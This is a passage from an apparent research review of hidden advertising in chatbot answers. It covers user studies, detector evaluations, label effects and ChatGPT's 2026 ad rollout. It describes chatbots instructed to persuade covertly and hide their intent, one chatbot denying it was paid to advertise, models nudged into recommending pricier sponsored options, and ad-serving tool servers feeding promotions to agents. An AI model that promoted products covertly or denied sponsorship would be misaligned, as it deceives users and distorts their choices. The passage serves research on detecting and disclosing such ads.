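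The chat logs are more direct evidence of what participants noticed. Roughly 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertising during the chat, including one who asked "are you a spokesbot" for a company it had mentioned three times. Nobody had told these participants to look for ads, though some had a "Sponsored" link on the screen. Others no doubt recognised the ads and continued with their meal plans without mentioning them.

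(The study also asked people whether they would be able to detect chatbot ads. About 35% said yes, 35% said no and 30% said it depended. This measures confidence, not how many ads anyone detected.)

### A larger test with current models

The largest of these experiments, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. A random fifth of the books the system showed them were "sponsored". The readers were in five groups of about 400. One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top, and the other four used a chatbot running on one of five leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

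Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they had perceived any bias or promotion. Those who said yes then named the products they thought the system had favoured.

| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
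| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is the share of the products a person named that were sponsored, and it is zero for anyone who reported no bias. A low score could therefore mean that few people suspected anything or that many suspected the wrong books.

With the openly persuasive chatbot, 22.3% of participants reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored. When the chatbot was instructed to hide its intent, 14.6% reported bias, and 68.0% of the books they named were sponsored. The scores were low mainly because most participants suspected nothing. Those who did become suspicious usually named sponsored books.

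Salvi and colleagues had no group without sponsored products, so they can't give a true false-alarm rate. The group whose chatbot described books neutrally comes fairly close, since only the order of the books favoured the sponsors. The people in that group who reported bias had an accuracy of 37.6%. Dividing the group's score of 3.6% by that accuracy suggests that about 10% of the group reported bias. If so, the rate of suspicion was only about five percentage points higher for the chatbot that hid its persuasion than for the neutral one. But users of the chatbot that hid its persuasion named the right books far more often, so some of them had noticed real bias.

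*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Liao, Sun and Evans, 2026) tested ads in AI overviews, the generated summaries at the top of some search results. The study assigned 303 people to one of four ad positions, with or without a disclosure. People were less likely to recognise the ads inside the overviews, even with the disclosure. This suggests that placing an ad inside a generated answer helps hide it, though each of the eight combinations had only about 38 people.

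### When readers do recognise an ad

Heineking and colleagues cite a model from research on sponsored news that helps explain why some ads stand out. In this model, by Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans, readers can recognise a covert ad because they notice and understand a disclosure, or because something in the ad itself shows that it is advertising. Once they recognise it, they can use what they know about persuasion, for example by discounting the praise or looking for what the ad leaves out.

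Readers rarely recognise advertising even in news, where labels are common. In an experiment with 800 US adults, fewer than one in ten recognised a sponsored article as advertising. On social media, people notice logos, glossy pictures and "shop now" buttons before they notice a disclosure. A plain-text chatbot answer has none of these, so readers can judge only by the wording, the number of brands and whether the product belongs in the answer.

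Answers that name many brands are easy to recognise as advertising. Zelch and colleagues show an answer about organising a dinner party that names about ten, from Hallmark invitations to the Trello planning app. The people who commented before the disclosure recognised the advertising, and one wrote, "Advert. Would not trust as obviously paid sponsorship and not impartial advice". Texts with four or more brands drew an average of 1.6 comments for GPT-4 and 2.5 for YouChat, compared with between 0.4 and 1.3 for texts with one to three brands. The longer lists of brands also came from different queries and a different instruction, so the number of brands may not explain the whole difference.

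Readers also notice a product that doesn't belong. In the study by Tang and colleagues, one participant flagged a passage where the chatbot had worked the design service Canva into a teacher's cover letter. Another said some of the ads were decent and useful for a question about cleaning the bathroom, but didn't want product links in a cover letter. An ad for a tea bottle at the end of an answer about coffee makers would probably stand out for the same reason.

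But readers disagree about what belongs in an answer. When a recipe included Maggi seasoning, one participant in the study by Zelch and colleagues thought it didn't seem forced because the recipe required it. Another thought the recipe didn't require it, "so it's an obvious advert". They disagreed because they had different ideas about cooking. Whether an ad is obvious may therefore depend on the reader, in which case studies can only measure the share of readers who find it obvious.

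Experience with chatbots matters too. Of Tang and colleagues' 179 participants, 173 had used ChatGPT before, and one called the advertising "fairly obvious because most LLMs do not do that". Brand names will no longer look strange if people come to expect them in every answer, although people may also become more suspicious in general. Salvi and colleagues expect detection to rise gradually as consumers learn that AI can try to persuade them.

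Better writing seems to help hide an ad. A participant described the GPT-3.5 chatbot as "more of a salesperson", and people who had used it saw its products more negatively than people who had used GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and the book experiment used much stronger ones. Even so, about a fifth of users noticed the promotion when the models had no instruction to be discreet. A stronger model can evidently hide an ad better when the company wants it to, but it doesn't always do so without being instructed.

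### Whether ads make people trust the answer less

People say they would mind ads in chatbot answers. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) surveyed 48 people, and more than a third of the responses about concerns mentioned trust and objectivity. One person worried that people "often fail to notice" hidden ads because they trust AI. These responses are about the idea of such ads, and people often react more mildly to an actual answer that contains one.

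Zelch and colleagues had the same people rate the same texts before and after the disclosure. For general queries, the average informativeness rating fell from 5.0 to 4.9 for GPT-4's answers and from 4.6 to 4.4 for YouChat's. The averages for recipes fell by similarly small amounts on the six-point scale, though informativeness fell by 0.3 for some groups of texts with two or three brands. However, these ratings measure quality, so they may not show whether readers stopped believing that the texts were impartial.

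Tang and colleagues asked about credibility, helpfulness and other qualities, but they compared separate groups, so they did not measure a change in anyone's trust. The GPT-4o chatbot with unlabelled ads scored highest of the six groups on credibility and helpfulness. The version with labelled ads scored lower than the unlabelled version on every scale, but still higher than the ad-free GPT-4o chatbot on credibility and helpfulness.

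The researchers have a plausible explanation for why ads, surprisingly, made the chatbot seem more credible. The ads came with links to the products, and some participants took these for references. One said that the chatbot "seemed to pull information from credible sources". The links, rather than the promotional wording, may therefore have raised the score. With about 30 people in each group, some of the difference could also be due to chance.

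Twenty-two participants said that the ads and product placements had reduced their trust, and one was angry that the chatbot had denied being paid to advertise. *Monetizing the Conversation* (Zhuang, Chen and Wan, 2026) reports two online experiments in which introducing ads did not lower users' trust or satisfaction. The ads included native ads as well as images and text at the top, at the bottom or in a sidebar, so this result covers more than hidden ads.

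The book experiment used money instead of ratings. Participants could keep their chosen book or take $1, and could choose again after the researchers told them about the sponsorship. In each of the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, the share who kept the book fell by about five percentage points, from around 35%. It barely changed among people who had used the search page. So learning about the sponsorship led some people to give up the book, but most of those who had kept it at first still did.

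### Influence on people who recognise nothing

The same experiment gives the best evidence that an ad can work on people who don't recognise it. Of the people who used the openly persuasive chatbot, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, against 26.8% for the neutral one, a difference of 34.4 percentage points. Only 22.3% reported any bias. Even if the persuasion changed the choice of everyone who reported bias, about 12 in every hundred users must have changed their choice without reporting any.

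The argument doesn't work for the chatbot that hid its intent. It persuaded about 14 more people in every hundred than the neutral version did, and about 15 in every hundred reported bias, so the extra people it persuaded could all be among those who reported bias. That would be surprising, because people who suspect a sales pitch should be harder to persuade, but we can't rule it out from the totals alone.

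Part of the influence came from what the chatbot said about other books. The persuasive models used superlatives and emotional language for nearly all the sponsored books and seldom for the rest. They described the unsponsored books flatly and added warnings and reservations. Those reservations were the strongest predictor of whether someone chose a sponsored book. The researchers did not control how often the models used them, so this is a correlation, but it suggests that some of the most effective promotion is outside the sentence about the product. A reader who checks that sentence for exaggeration may find nothing wrong and may not notice how flatly the chatbot described the other four books.

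An ad may also affect readers who don't notice the brand. Zhuang and colleagues found that few people explicitly recognised the brands in native ads, but the ads still left an implicit memory, which affects behaviour without the person recalling its source. For example, a brand may feel familiar in a shop to someone who would say they had never heard of it. In that case, even a careful question about which brands an answer mentioned would miss part of the ad's effect.

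Liao and colleagues found that people who were less likely to recognise an ad had a higher intention to buy the product. This fits the idea that recognising an ad protects people from its influence. The causation could also run the other way, since somebody who already likes a product may be slower to see that a mention of it is an ad.

### What a label changes

Tang and colleagues write that "49.15% of participants did not notice any ads" even with a disclosure, but this figure seems to be the share of people who missed the label. In the groups with labelled ads, 29 people neither noticed nor clicked the "Sponsored" link, and 29 out of 59 is 49.15%. The published sizes of those groups add up to 58, but 59 is the only nearby total that gives this percentage. The later slides for *Ads That Talk Back* report that 51.7% noticed the disclosure, which is 30 out of 58. Many of the people who missed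 the label may have noticed a brand, and some may have recognised an ad from its wording.

A larger label would probably work better than one that half the users miss, but seeing a label isn't always enough to change what people choose. In the book experiment, participants received a warning that the chatbot would promote some products, and the sponsored books carried a visible label. The share who chose a sponsored book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, a drop that was not statistically significant.

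The detection score in that group was 35.1%, and Salvi and colleagues conclude that nearly two in three people failed to identify the promoted products. This may underestimate the participants, because they were asked whether they had perceived bias or steering. Someone could see the word "Sponsored", understand it and still feel that the chatbot had given fair advice. Salvi and colleagues also suggest that people may have registered the labels without connecting them to bias. If so, the score measures how many people judged the chatbot to be biased and named the right books, rather than how many recognized the ads.

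The experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggests that a label would have to disclose a chatbot's instructions to reduce its influence. Without a label, their chatbot moved people's support for a policy by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent notice that the content was AI-generated made practically no difference, although 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it. The shift was only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the same notice along with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal.

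Those people had learned something new, since few could have known what the chatbot's operators had told it to do. Everyone already knew that they were talking to a machine. A "Sponsored" label falls between these two disclosures, because readers learn that money is involved but not how the chatbot will word its answers. The comparison is only suggestive because political opinions and book choices are so different, and the study can't show which part of the longer disclosure was responsible for the effect.

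Labels also change where people want the ad to be. Ai and colleagues showed people pairs of answers that differed only in whether an ad came at the front, early in the text, late in the text or at the end. The researchers used people's choices to calculate a score for each position, with the four scores adding up to 1.

| Position of the ad | Overall preference, unlabelled | Overall preference, labelled |
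|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.132 | 0.176 |
| Late in the text | 0.352 | 0.252 |
| End | 0.281 | 0.364 |

The raters knew they were comparing ads, so these scores don't show what an unsuspecting reader would notice. The raters tended to dislike positions where the ad was easier to see, and they preferred unlabeled ads late in the text, surrounded by the answer. A company that gave users the version they preferred could therefore end up hiding its ads better. They preferred labeled ads at the end, where an ad is easier to separate from the advice.

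### What the studies leave uncertain

The largest gap in these studies is data on false alarms, where readers suspect an ad that isn't there. Zelch and colleagues showed people no ad-free texts for comparison, and Salvi and colleagues had sponsored products in every group. Tang and colleagues did include 57 people who used a chatbot without ads, and asked participants whether they thought the chatbot was advertising to them, so those 57 people's answers could provide a false-alarm rate. That rate would be useful because unpaid chatbot answers are often full of enthusiastic recommendations, and a reader who suspects every brand name would catch all the ads without being able to tell them from ordinary advice.

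Apart from those in the book experiment, most groups are small. In a group of 30 people, a result of 67% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, so the difference between the lowest and highest rates at which people noticed brands in the study by Tang and colleagues may be due to chance.

Every study that measured whether people recognize ads without being warned observed them for a single session. Someone who uses the same chatbot for months might notice that it keeps recommending one airline, or might come to trust it so much that they stop checking. In the study by Tang and colleagues, the chatbot could put an ad in any answer even remotely relevant to the advertised product. The researchers point out that rarer ads might annoy people less and be even harder to spot.

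The participants were not spending their own money, either. Someone choosing a free book has little reason to wonder who benefits from the advice. They might read far more suspiciously when choosing a mortgage, but nobody has yet repeated the experiment with mortgages.

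## Comparing readers and detectors on the same ads

Anyone who uses an evasion score to measure how well ads are hidden assumes that people will probably miss an ad that the detector missed. That assumption is justified only if detectors and readers rely on the same cues, or at least on cues that tend to occur together.

Kim and colleagues seem to assume this when they discuss temperature, the randomness setting of the ad-writing model. In 17 of 18 comparisons, their detectors caught fewer of the ads written at the lower temperature. The researchers suggest that the ads blended in better because the writing was more coherent, which would be a reason for people to miss them too. But the same drop could occur if the lower temperature merely removed unusual phrases that the detectors had learned to detect. Readers might not have cared about those phrases.

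### Do detectors and readers use the same cues?

A detector learns whatever separates the ads in its training data from the other text. In earlier tests, this included stock openings such as "for those who" and, apparently, bold type, neither of which has much to do with whether a product belongs in the answer.

Readers describe different cues. Tang and colleagues asked participants how they thought they could tell that a chatbot was advertising. Their answers included direct references to brands, irrelevant or out-of-context content, and visual signs such as links. Readers judge relevance by comparing the answer with their own question, which many detectors never receive. Readers may also know the brands. Someone who knows that Bird & Blend sells tea will find the name odd in a list of coffee makers. A reader can also grow suspicious when a chatbot mentions the same company for the third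 time, but a detector that scores each answer separately can't take the earlier mentions into account.

Some cues, such as an abrupt change of subject, can reveal an ad to both readers and sentence-pair detectors. But a link could have opposite effects. Some of Tang and colleagues' participants mistook ad links for references, while a detector trained on ads with links would probably learn to treat a link as a sign of an ad.

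Ad position is a better test because researchers can change it without changing much else. Ai and colleagues asked people which position they preferred and where the ad was easier to notice. For unlabelled ads, the visibility scores were 0.802 at the front, 0.136 at the end, 0.046 early in the text and 0.017 late in the text. The ratio of two scores gives the odds of people choosing one position over the other, ignoring ties. People were about 47 times as likely to pick the ad at the front as easier to notice than to pick the ad late in the text.

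Two of the detectors that Heineking and colleagues tested, the random forest and the SVM, score each sentence separately, so moving an ad without rewording it would not change its score. An advertiser could therefore make an ad much less noticeable to people by moving it, without affecting whether these detectors flag it.

The visibility scores may reflect more than position. A model reworded the ad to suit each place, and the researchers chose the two places inside the text where the ad best fitted the neighbouring sentences. That fit may have made those ads less visible to people, and it might also affect a sentence-pair detector. Still, the premise looks at best partly true.

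### Four possible outcomes for each ad

A detector and a reader can each recognise or miss an ad. The table shows the main evidence for each of the four combinations.

| | Reader recognises the ad | Reader misses the ad |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector catches the ad** | Detectors and forewarned readers can both find ads from the 2024 Webis collection | Unwarned readers often miss ads of a kind that detectors catch, but the evidence comes from different texts |
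| **Detector misses the ad** | Annotators looking for ads found 47 of 50 that GPT-4 had missed | The annotators missed the other three |

The bottom row comes from the labelling exercise by Schmidt and colleagues, which is useful because GPT-4 and human annotators judged the same texts. However, it only weakly supports the idea that readers easily notice ads that detectors miss, because GPT-4 was a poor detector and the annotators were looking for ads.

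Email spammers wrote "V1agra" to get past filters that looked for the usual spelling, but people who opened the message could still see that it advertised Viagra. An ad in a chatbot answer could similarly escape a detector by avoiding a few telltale phrases, while readers might still notice it because it promotes a product that has nothing to do with the question.

Those three are the only known cases of ads that both readers and detectors missed. Other ads are plausible candidates, such as those the Touché organisers' detector missed because the product was also the subject of the query. Readers would have little reason to suspect these ads either, but nobody showed the ads to unsuspecting readers.

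An attention check provides part of the evidence that readers and detectors can find the same kind of ad. Ai and colleagues took their ads from the 2024 Webis collection, where trained detectors have reached a recall above 0.9, and had a model adapt them. Annotators had to copy out the ad from each answer, and the researchers replaced the judgements of those who copied the wrong text. The annotators who passed had therefore found the ad, even when it had no label. It would be useful to know how often people failed on the first attempt, because that would measure how hard an ad is to find for a reader who knows it is there.

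Ads that a detector catches but a reader misses are probably common. Detectors find most inserted ads that resemble their training data, but most participants in the study by Zelch and colleagues made no comment about ads before the researchers disclosed them. In the study by Salvi and colleagues, fewer than a quarter of those who used the persuasive chatbots without labels reported any bias. Schmidt and colleagues cite an experiment by Spatharioti and colleagues in which people who used a search engine built on a language model had high confidence in its information even when it was wrong. People who don't question the facts in an answer seem unlikely to ask whether someone paid to influence it.

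Research on telling machine-written text from human writing suggests the same thing by analogy. *A Survey on LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2023) cites 2020 work by Ippolito and colleagues suggesting that people may be worse than detection algorithms at recognising machine-written text. People are good at finding errors in such text, while algorithms can use statistical patterns that readers can't see. The analogy is limited because a machine wrote the chatbot's whole answer, including the ad, so general signs of machine writing won't separate the ad from the rest. The reader has to judge a sentence's purpose instead of its author.

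### Why two separate miss rates aren't enough

Detector tests measure how often detectors miss ads, and user studies measure how often readers miss them, but these rates barely narrow down how many ads both miss. If a detector misses 40 of 100 ads and a typical reader misses 60 of the same 100, the number missed by both could be anywhere from 0 to 40.

| How the misses overlap | Ads that both miss | Share of the detector's misses that the reader also misses |
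|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 0 | 0% |
| As if unrelated | 24 | 60% |
| As much as possible | 40 | 100% |

An evasion score of 0.40 is compatible with every row. In the top row, the reader recognises every ad that the detector misses. In the middle row, the reader misses 60% of both the ads that escape the detector and the ads that it catches, so knowing that an ad escaped doesn't help us predict whether the reader will miss it. The inference from detectors to people works only if the overlap between the ads they miss is larger than in the middle row.

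Measuring the overlap requires testing readers and detectors on the same ads. Such a test is expensive with human readers, and several research teams have tried language models instead.

### Models in place of readers

*GEM-BENCH* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of adding ads to chatbot answers. A language model scored most of the answers on six scales, including one called "Notice". The researchers also recruited 118 people to rate 40 answers on the same scales. The people's average ratings correlated with the model's scores at 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. When the researchers split the people into two random halves, the halves' ratings correlated at 0.84, so the model came fairly close to the agreement among people.

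That is encouraging for judgements of general quality, but it doesn't show that the model can predict whether readers will recognise an ad. The 0.73 seems to cover all six scales, most of which concern things like accuracy and trust. The Notice scale also mixes two questions, whether users would notice the product and how they would feel about it. The judge rates each as bad, moderate or good. An ad that everyone noticed and hated would presumably get one "good" and one "bad", for a total of 60 points, the same total as two "moderates" for an ad that people half noticed and felt neutral about.

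The mixed scale affects the results. When Hu and colleagues increased the number of ads in an answer from one to five, the Notice score fell, which they attribute to attitudes becoming more negative as the ads became denser. Anyone who took the score as a measure of visibility would conclude that five ads are harder to notice than one.

Lin and colleagues also use a model as a judge in their work on *AdSteer*. They ask it whether users would notice the promoted items, but they give it a list of those items, which makes it a poor substitute for a reader who doesn't know there is an ad. The model rates links as noticeable and likely to attract a click, barely noticeable, or not noticeable. None of these ratings fits a link that users see clearly and ignore, which is how many people treat ads.

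The benchmark by Ai and colleagues allows a more direct check, because people and models answered the same question about which ad was easier to notice. On unlabelled ads, the eight leading models matched the human answer 52% to 65% of the time. Part of the disagreement may come from ties, which the models chose in only 1% to 9% of cases. But the models were also inconsistent, and even the most consistent one changed its answer about visibility 17% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two versions.

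Training on human judgements raised the score of Qwen3-8B, a small model, from 32% to 70% on the same question, ahead of all eight larger models. A detector might therefore learn readers' cues if researchers trained it on readers' judgements. But Qwen3-8B may have learned only something simple. The published visibility scores imply that a fixed rule would match about 86% of the human choices that weren't ties. That rule ranks the front first, then the end, then early and late in the text.

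### Noticing more ads without telling them apart better

A comparison between readers and detectors also has to account for false alarms, since someone who calls every answer an ad will recognise all the ads. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate sensitivity (how well a person can tell two things apart) from response bias (how readily they say yes).

The theory assumes that every answer gives the reader some impression of how much it resembles an ad. Ads tend to give stronger impressions than ad-free answers, but the two ranges overlap. The reader says "ad" when the impression is stronger than some personal cutoff. Two rates are needed to work out what is going on: the hit rate, which is the share of ads that the reader calls ads, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of ad-free answers that the reader calls ads. Sensitivity is then

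d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. If d' is 0, the reader can't tell ads from ad-free answers. If it is 1, the typical ad gives an impression one standard deviation stronger than the typical ad-free answer.

Suppose researchers warn one group of readers that some answers may contain ads and tell another group nothing. Both groups read the same mixture of answers with and without ads.

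| Group | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwarned | 31% | 7% | −0.50 − (−1.48) ≈ 1.0 |
| Warned | 69% | 31% | 0.50 − (−0.50) ≈ 1.0 |

The warned readers report more than twice as many of the ads. A study without ad-free answers would have only the hit rates and would conclude that the warning made people much better at recognising ads. In fact, they are no better at telling ads from ordinary answers. They have lowered their cutoff, so they also suspect 31% of the innocent answers. A common measure of response bias is

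c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)] / 2

This value falls from about 1 in the unwarned group, which is reluctant to say "ad", to 0 in the warned group, which favors neither answer. The warning could still be worthwhile for people who would rather suspect an honest recommendation than fall for a paid one.

We can't calculate d' from Salvi and colleagues' results because their study had no group without sponsored books. The books that people named as promoted offer a partial check on whether their suspicions had a basis, since random naming would be right about 20% of the time. Among people who reported bias, those who had used the search page were right 24.4% of the time, barely better than chance. Those who had used the openly persuasive chatbot were right 80.1% of the time, so their suspicions clearly had some basis.

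The same formula works for detectors. The recall of the naive Bayes baseline from the 2025 Touché competition ranged from 26% to 97% across its three thresholds, but the formula gives a d' between 0.1 and 0.2 at each one. Changing the threshold changed how often the baseline labelled an answer as containing an ad, but barely affected how well it distinguished answers with ads from those without.

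The competition's winner had a d' of about 2.0, while the detector by Kamani and colleagues, which came second, had about 2.6. By this measure the runner-up was better at telling ads from other answers, and the winner caught more ads partly because it was readier to say "ad". (The calculation assumes that impressions of ads and ad-free answers vary equally and follow a bell curve, which may not be true of a detector's scores.)

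In Schmidt and colleagues' exercise, the annotators called 47 of the 50 ads (94%) advertising, but also 26 of the 50 responses without an inserted ad (52%), which gives human readers a d' of roughly 1.5. This figure can't be compared fairly with the detectors' figures because GPT-4 had misjudged every one of those texts. The ads were probably less obvious than most, and the ad-free responses sounded more like advertising than most. The hit rate alone is misleading because it leaves out how often the annotators saw advertising in responses without an inserted ad.

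### An experiment that would measure the gap

To find out how well detector scores predict what readers notice, researchers would need to give detectors and readers the same answers. They could start with 60 questions about products and prepare three versions of each answer. One would contain an inserted ad, and another an unpaid, factual sentence about the same product, written by the same model. The third would be the chatbot's original answer with its organic recommendations.

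The factual sentence would show whether detectors or people react to any inserted text. The original answer would show how often ordinary recommendations arouse suspicion. Researchers would also have to check that the ads are there, because in one of Hu and colleagues' tests, Tang and colleagues' advertising method left the ad out of about a third of the answers.

The researchers should choose 30 ads that several detectors with different training catch and 30 that those detectors miss. A random sample might contain very few misses, which matter most here. Choosing ads this way would make misses more common than they are in practice, so the researchers would have to reweight the results before estimating how many ads fall into each of the four combinations.

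Unwarned participants would each read one chatbot answer while doing something ordinary, such as choosing a coffee maker. They would first comment freely, then list any products they remembered, and finally say whether they thought anyone had paid for a mention and, if so, which mention. This order separates noticing a brand from recognizing an ad. Each person could read only one answer because the question about payment would make them suspicious of any later ones. With 20 readers for each of the 180 texts, the study would need 3,600 unwarned participants. Warned participants could judge 20 texts each, so 180 people would be enough.

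That is a large study, but not unreasonably so, since Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 people. If money were short, it would be better to cut the number of readers per text than the number of ads. With 600 readings each of the caught and missed ads, and recognition rates near 35%, the margin of error on the difference between the two rates would be about 5 percentage points if all the ads were equally recognisable. If recognition varied from ad to ad with a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin would be about 11 points, and extra readers would hardly reduce it.

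The main result would be how often unwarned people recognise the ads in each half. If they recognised 35% of the ads that detectors caught and 10% of those that detectors missed, with similar false alarm rates, an evasion score would be a useful guide to what people overlook. If they recognised 35% of both, the score would not help predict which ads people overlook. They might recognise more of the ads that detectors missed, and an advertiser who optimised against detectors would then be making the ads more obvious to people. Comparing d' between the warned and unwarned groups would show whether a warning helps people tell ads from non-ads or only makes them more suspicious.

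Researchers could start without recruiting new participants. Ai and colleagues have published a dataset of 258 conversations with an ad in each of four positions (1,032 unlabelled answers), along with people's judgements of which ads were easier to notice. Researchers could run existing detectors on these answers and check whether the ads people noticed more easily also get higher scores. The detectors should be trained on something other than the 2024 Webis collection, because the ads came from that collection and a detector trained on it might have memorized them.

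## What deployed chatbots can and cannot show

Researchers commissioned nearly all the ads in the studies described so far. Real companies now advertise in chatbots on a large scale, but the ads that outsiders have counted are labeled and appear outside the answer. Finding these ads doesn't require a detector, and they are poor evidence of whether anyone also pays for recommendations in the answer itself.

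### Chatbot advertising in late 2026

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test ads in ChatGPT, and began the test in the United States on February 9. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), logged-in adults see ads on the Free tier and on Go, a cheap subscription, while the other paid tiers have none. The system matches ads with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads they have interacted with. In OpenAI's illustration, ChatGPT gives tips for planning a potluck. A sponsored listing for an enchilada kit appears below the tips, with a note that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers.

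OpenAI promises to always label ads as sponsored and keep them visually separate from the answer. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised that "we will not accept money to influence the answer ChatGPT gives you", as quoted in The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent*.

OpenAI's advertising business has grown quickly, with ads in more than 40 countries and revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the end of August, according to *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI has also loosened its content rules. In February, it kept ads away from topics such as health and politics. By August, it had changed its rules four times since March and allowed some ads for health and finance, as Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*.

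For the first few months, most ads in ChatGPT consisted of a headline, a short description, an image and a link at the bottom of the conversation (Modern Retail, 2026). Carousels of several products followed in the summer. On October 5, OpenAI introduced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is generating an image (*Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026). It is testing them in the US, according to Osmundson's *OpenAI To Test Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026). At the end of the month, Schwartz's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Gets Wider Ads, Multi-Image Ads Expands, Expansion & More* (2026) reported a wider standard ad and a trial of ads with several images, open to all advertisers.

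None of these formats puts the ad into ChatGPT's answer, but Sponsored Agents, which OpenAI began testing in September, come closer. According to OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, a user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. Everything the agent writes is commercial, so a detector has no organic text to separate from the ad. The main concern is whether the user still remembers, ten messages later, that the business sponsors the agent.

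Other companies have made different choices. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* collects the companies' official positions as of May 2026. According to the 2026 paper, Google places ads in AI Overviews, its generated search summaries, and draws them from advertisers' existing search and shopping campaigns. Anthropic says its chatbot, Claude, will stay free of ads and of product placements the user didn't ask for.

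### What outsiders have counted

In *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT*, an article for the Brookings Institution, Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa (2026) discuss who sees ChatGPT's ads. They had carried out a "sock puppet audit" with Ro Encarnación, creating simulated accounts for different kinds of user and recording what ChatGPT showed each one. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers used 91 accounts and 335 prompts to hold more than 127,000 conversations, and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or just under three ads per hundred conversations.

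Accounts with lower incomes were more likely to get ads. The odds ratio was 0.98 for every extra $1,000 of median household income. If that ratio held over the whole income range, the odds for an account $50,000 richer than another would be 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, of the poorer account's odds. The study can't explain the pattern. Advertisers may have targeted certain users, or the simulated accounts may have had different conversations. The researchers found no significant effect of race, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

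A second count, by the search marketing company SE Ranking, found a much higher rate. It ran more than 50,000 commercial prompts and found ads on 25.94% of them, according to Search Engine Land's *Study*. The rate is probably higher mainly because of the choice of prompts, since people who ask what to buy are worth more to advertisers. SE Ranking's *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* reports that about one ad in seven had no topical connection to the prompt. An unrelated ad below an answer wastes the advertiser's money but doesn't change the advice. If the same ad were inside the answer, readers would probably recognise it, because they notice products that don't belong.

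### Why labelled ads say little about hidden ones

Friedler and colleagues' audit found the ads "clearly separated from the LLM's response text". Communicate Online concludes that ChatGPT's advertising does not, for now, appear to be embedded in its answers, but the audit's finding only weakly supports that conclusion. If a company had paid for a mention worded like ordinary advice, the researchers would have had no reason to count it among the 3,602 ads. The audit is good evidence that OpenAI keeps its labeled ads separate from ChatGPT's answers. It did not test whether companies also pay for mentions within those answers, and it gives no grounds for suspecting that they do.

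SE Ranking found that in 96.37% of placements, the advertiser was not among the sources the answer cited, and takes this to mean that paying for an ad rarely gets the advertiser into the answer. But testing that interpretation requires knowing how often the same advertisers would be cited in such answers without buying ads. If that rate were 2%, the remaining 3.63% would be nearly double it, while if it were 5%, advertisers would be cited less often than normal.

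An answer can also recommend a brand without citing its website, so counting cited sources would miss some mentions even with a comparison.

Experiments show that hidden promotion would be easy to arrange. *Just Ask for a Table* describes a study by Wu and colleagues in which most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price after a soft nudge in their instructions. Wu and colleagues had written the nudge themselves, but someone who sees the same recommendation in a commercial chatbot doesn't know what instructions the model received. A suspicious answer alone therefore can't establish paid promotion.

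Someone other than the chatbot company may have sold the promotion. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies ad-serving MCP servers, outside services that supply AI agents with ads as well as tools or data. An agent that repeated such an ad as advice would be passing on a promotion that its developer had not sold and might not know about.

### What a flag is worth when ads are rare

One could look for hidden ads by running a detector on a large number of real answers. The Touché organisers' own detector, the most accurate in the 2025 test, had a precision of 95.31% and a recall of 97.86% on a set in which about 30% of responses had ads. In 1,000 such responses, it would catch about 294 of the 300 ads and wrongly flag about 14 of the other 700 responses, a false alarm rate of 2.1%.

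If p is the share of answers with ads, the share of flags that are right is

precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false alarm rate)

The table applies this to 10,000 answers, assuming that the detector's error rates stay the same.

| Answers with ads | Ads caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2,936 | 144 | 95% |
| 10% | 979 | 186 | 84% |
| 1% | 98 | 204 | 32% |
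| 0.1% | 10 | 206 | 5% |
| None | 0 | 206 | 0% |

When 1% of answers have ads, nine in ten flags would be right only if the detector raised at most about 11 false alarms on the 9,900 ad-free answers, instead of 204. Nobody knows which row describes a real chatbot. We can't infer the rate of hidden ads from the rate of labelled ones, because a company could sell many labelled ads and no hidden ones.

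Even the total number of flags cannot reveal the share of answers with hidden ads unless the classifier's false alarm rate on that chatbot is known. With ads in 1% of answers there would be about 302 flags, against 206 with none. That difference is far too large to be chance, but it would also appear if there were no ads and the false alarm rate were 3% instead of 2.1%. The rate could easily vary that much, since some chatbots recommend products far more enthusiastically than others. To measure it, the investigator would need answers from the same chatbot that were certain to be free of ads, and no such answers are available.

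Testing only shopping questions would help if hidden ads were concentrated in the answers to them, because a larger share of the tested answers would contain ads. But a classifier is more likely to wrongly flag ad-free shopping advice than an answer about algebra.

### Evidence of payment from outside the text

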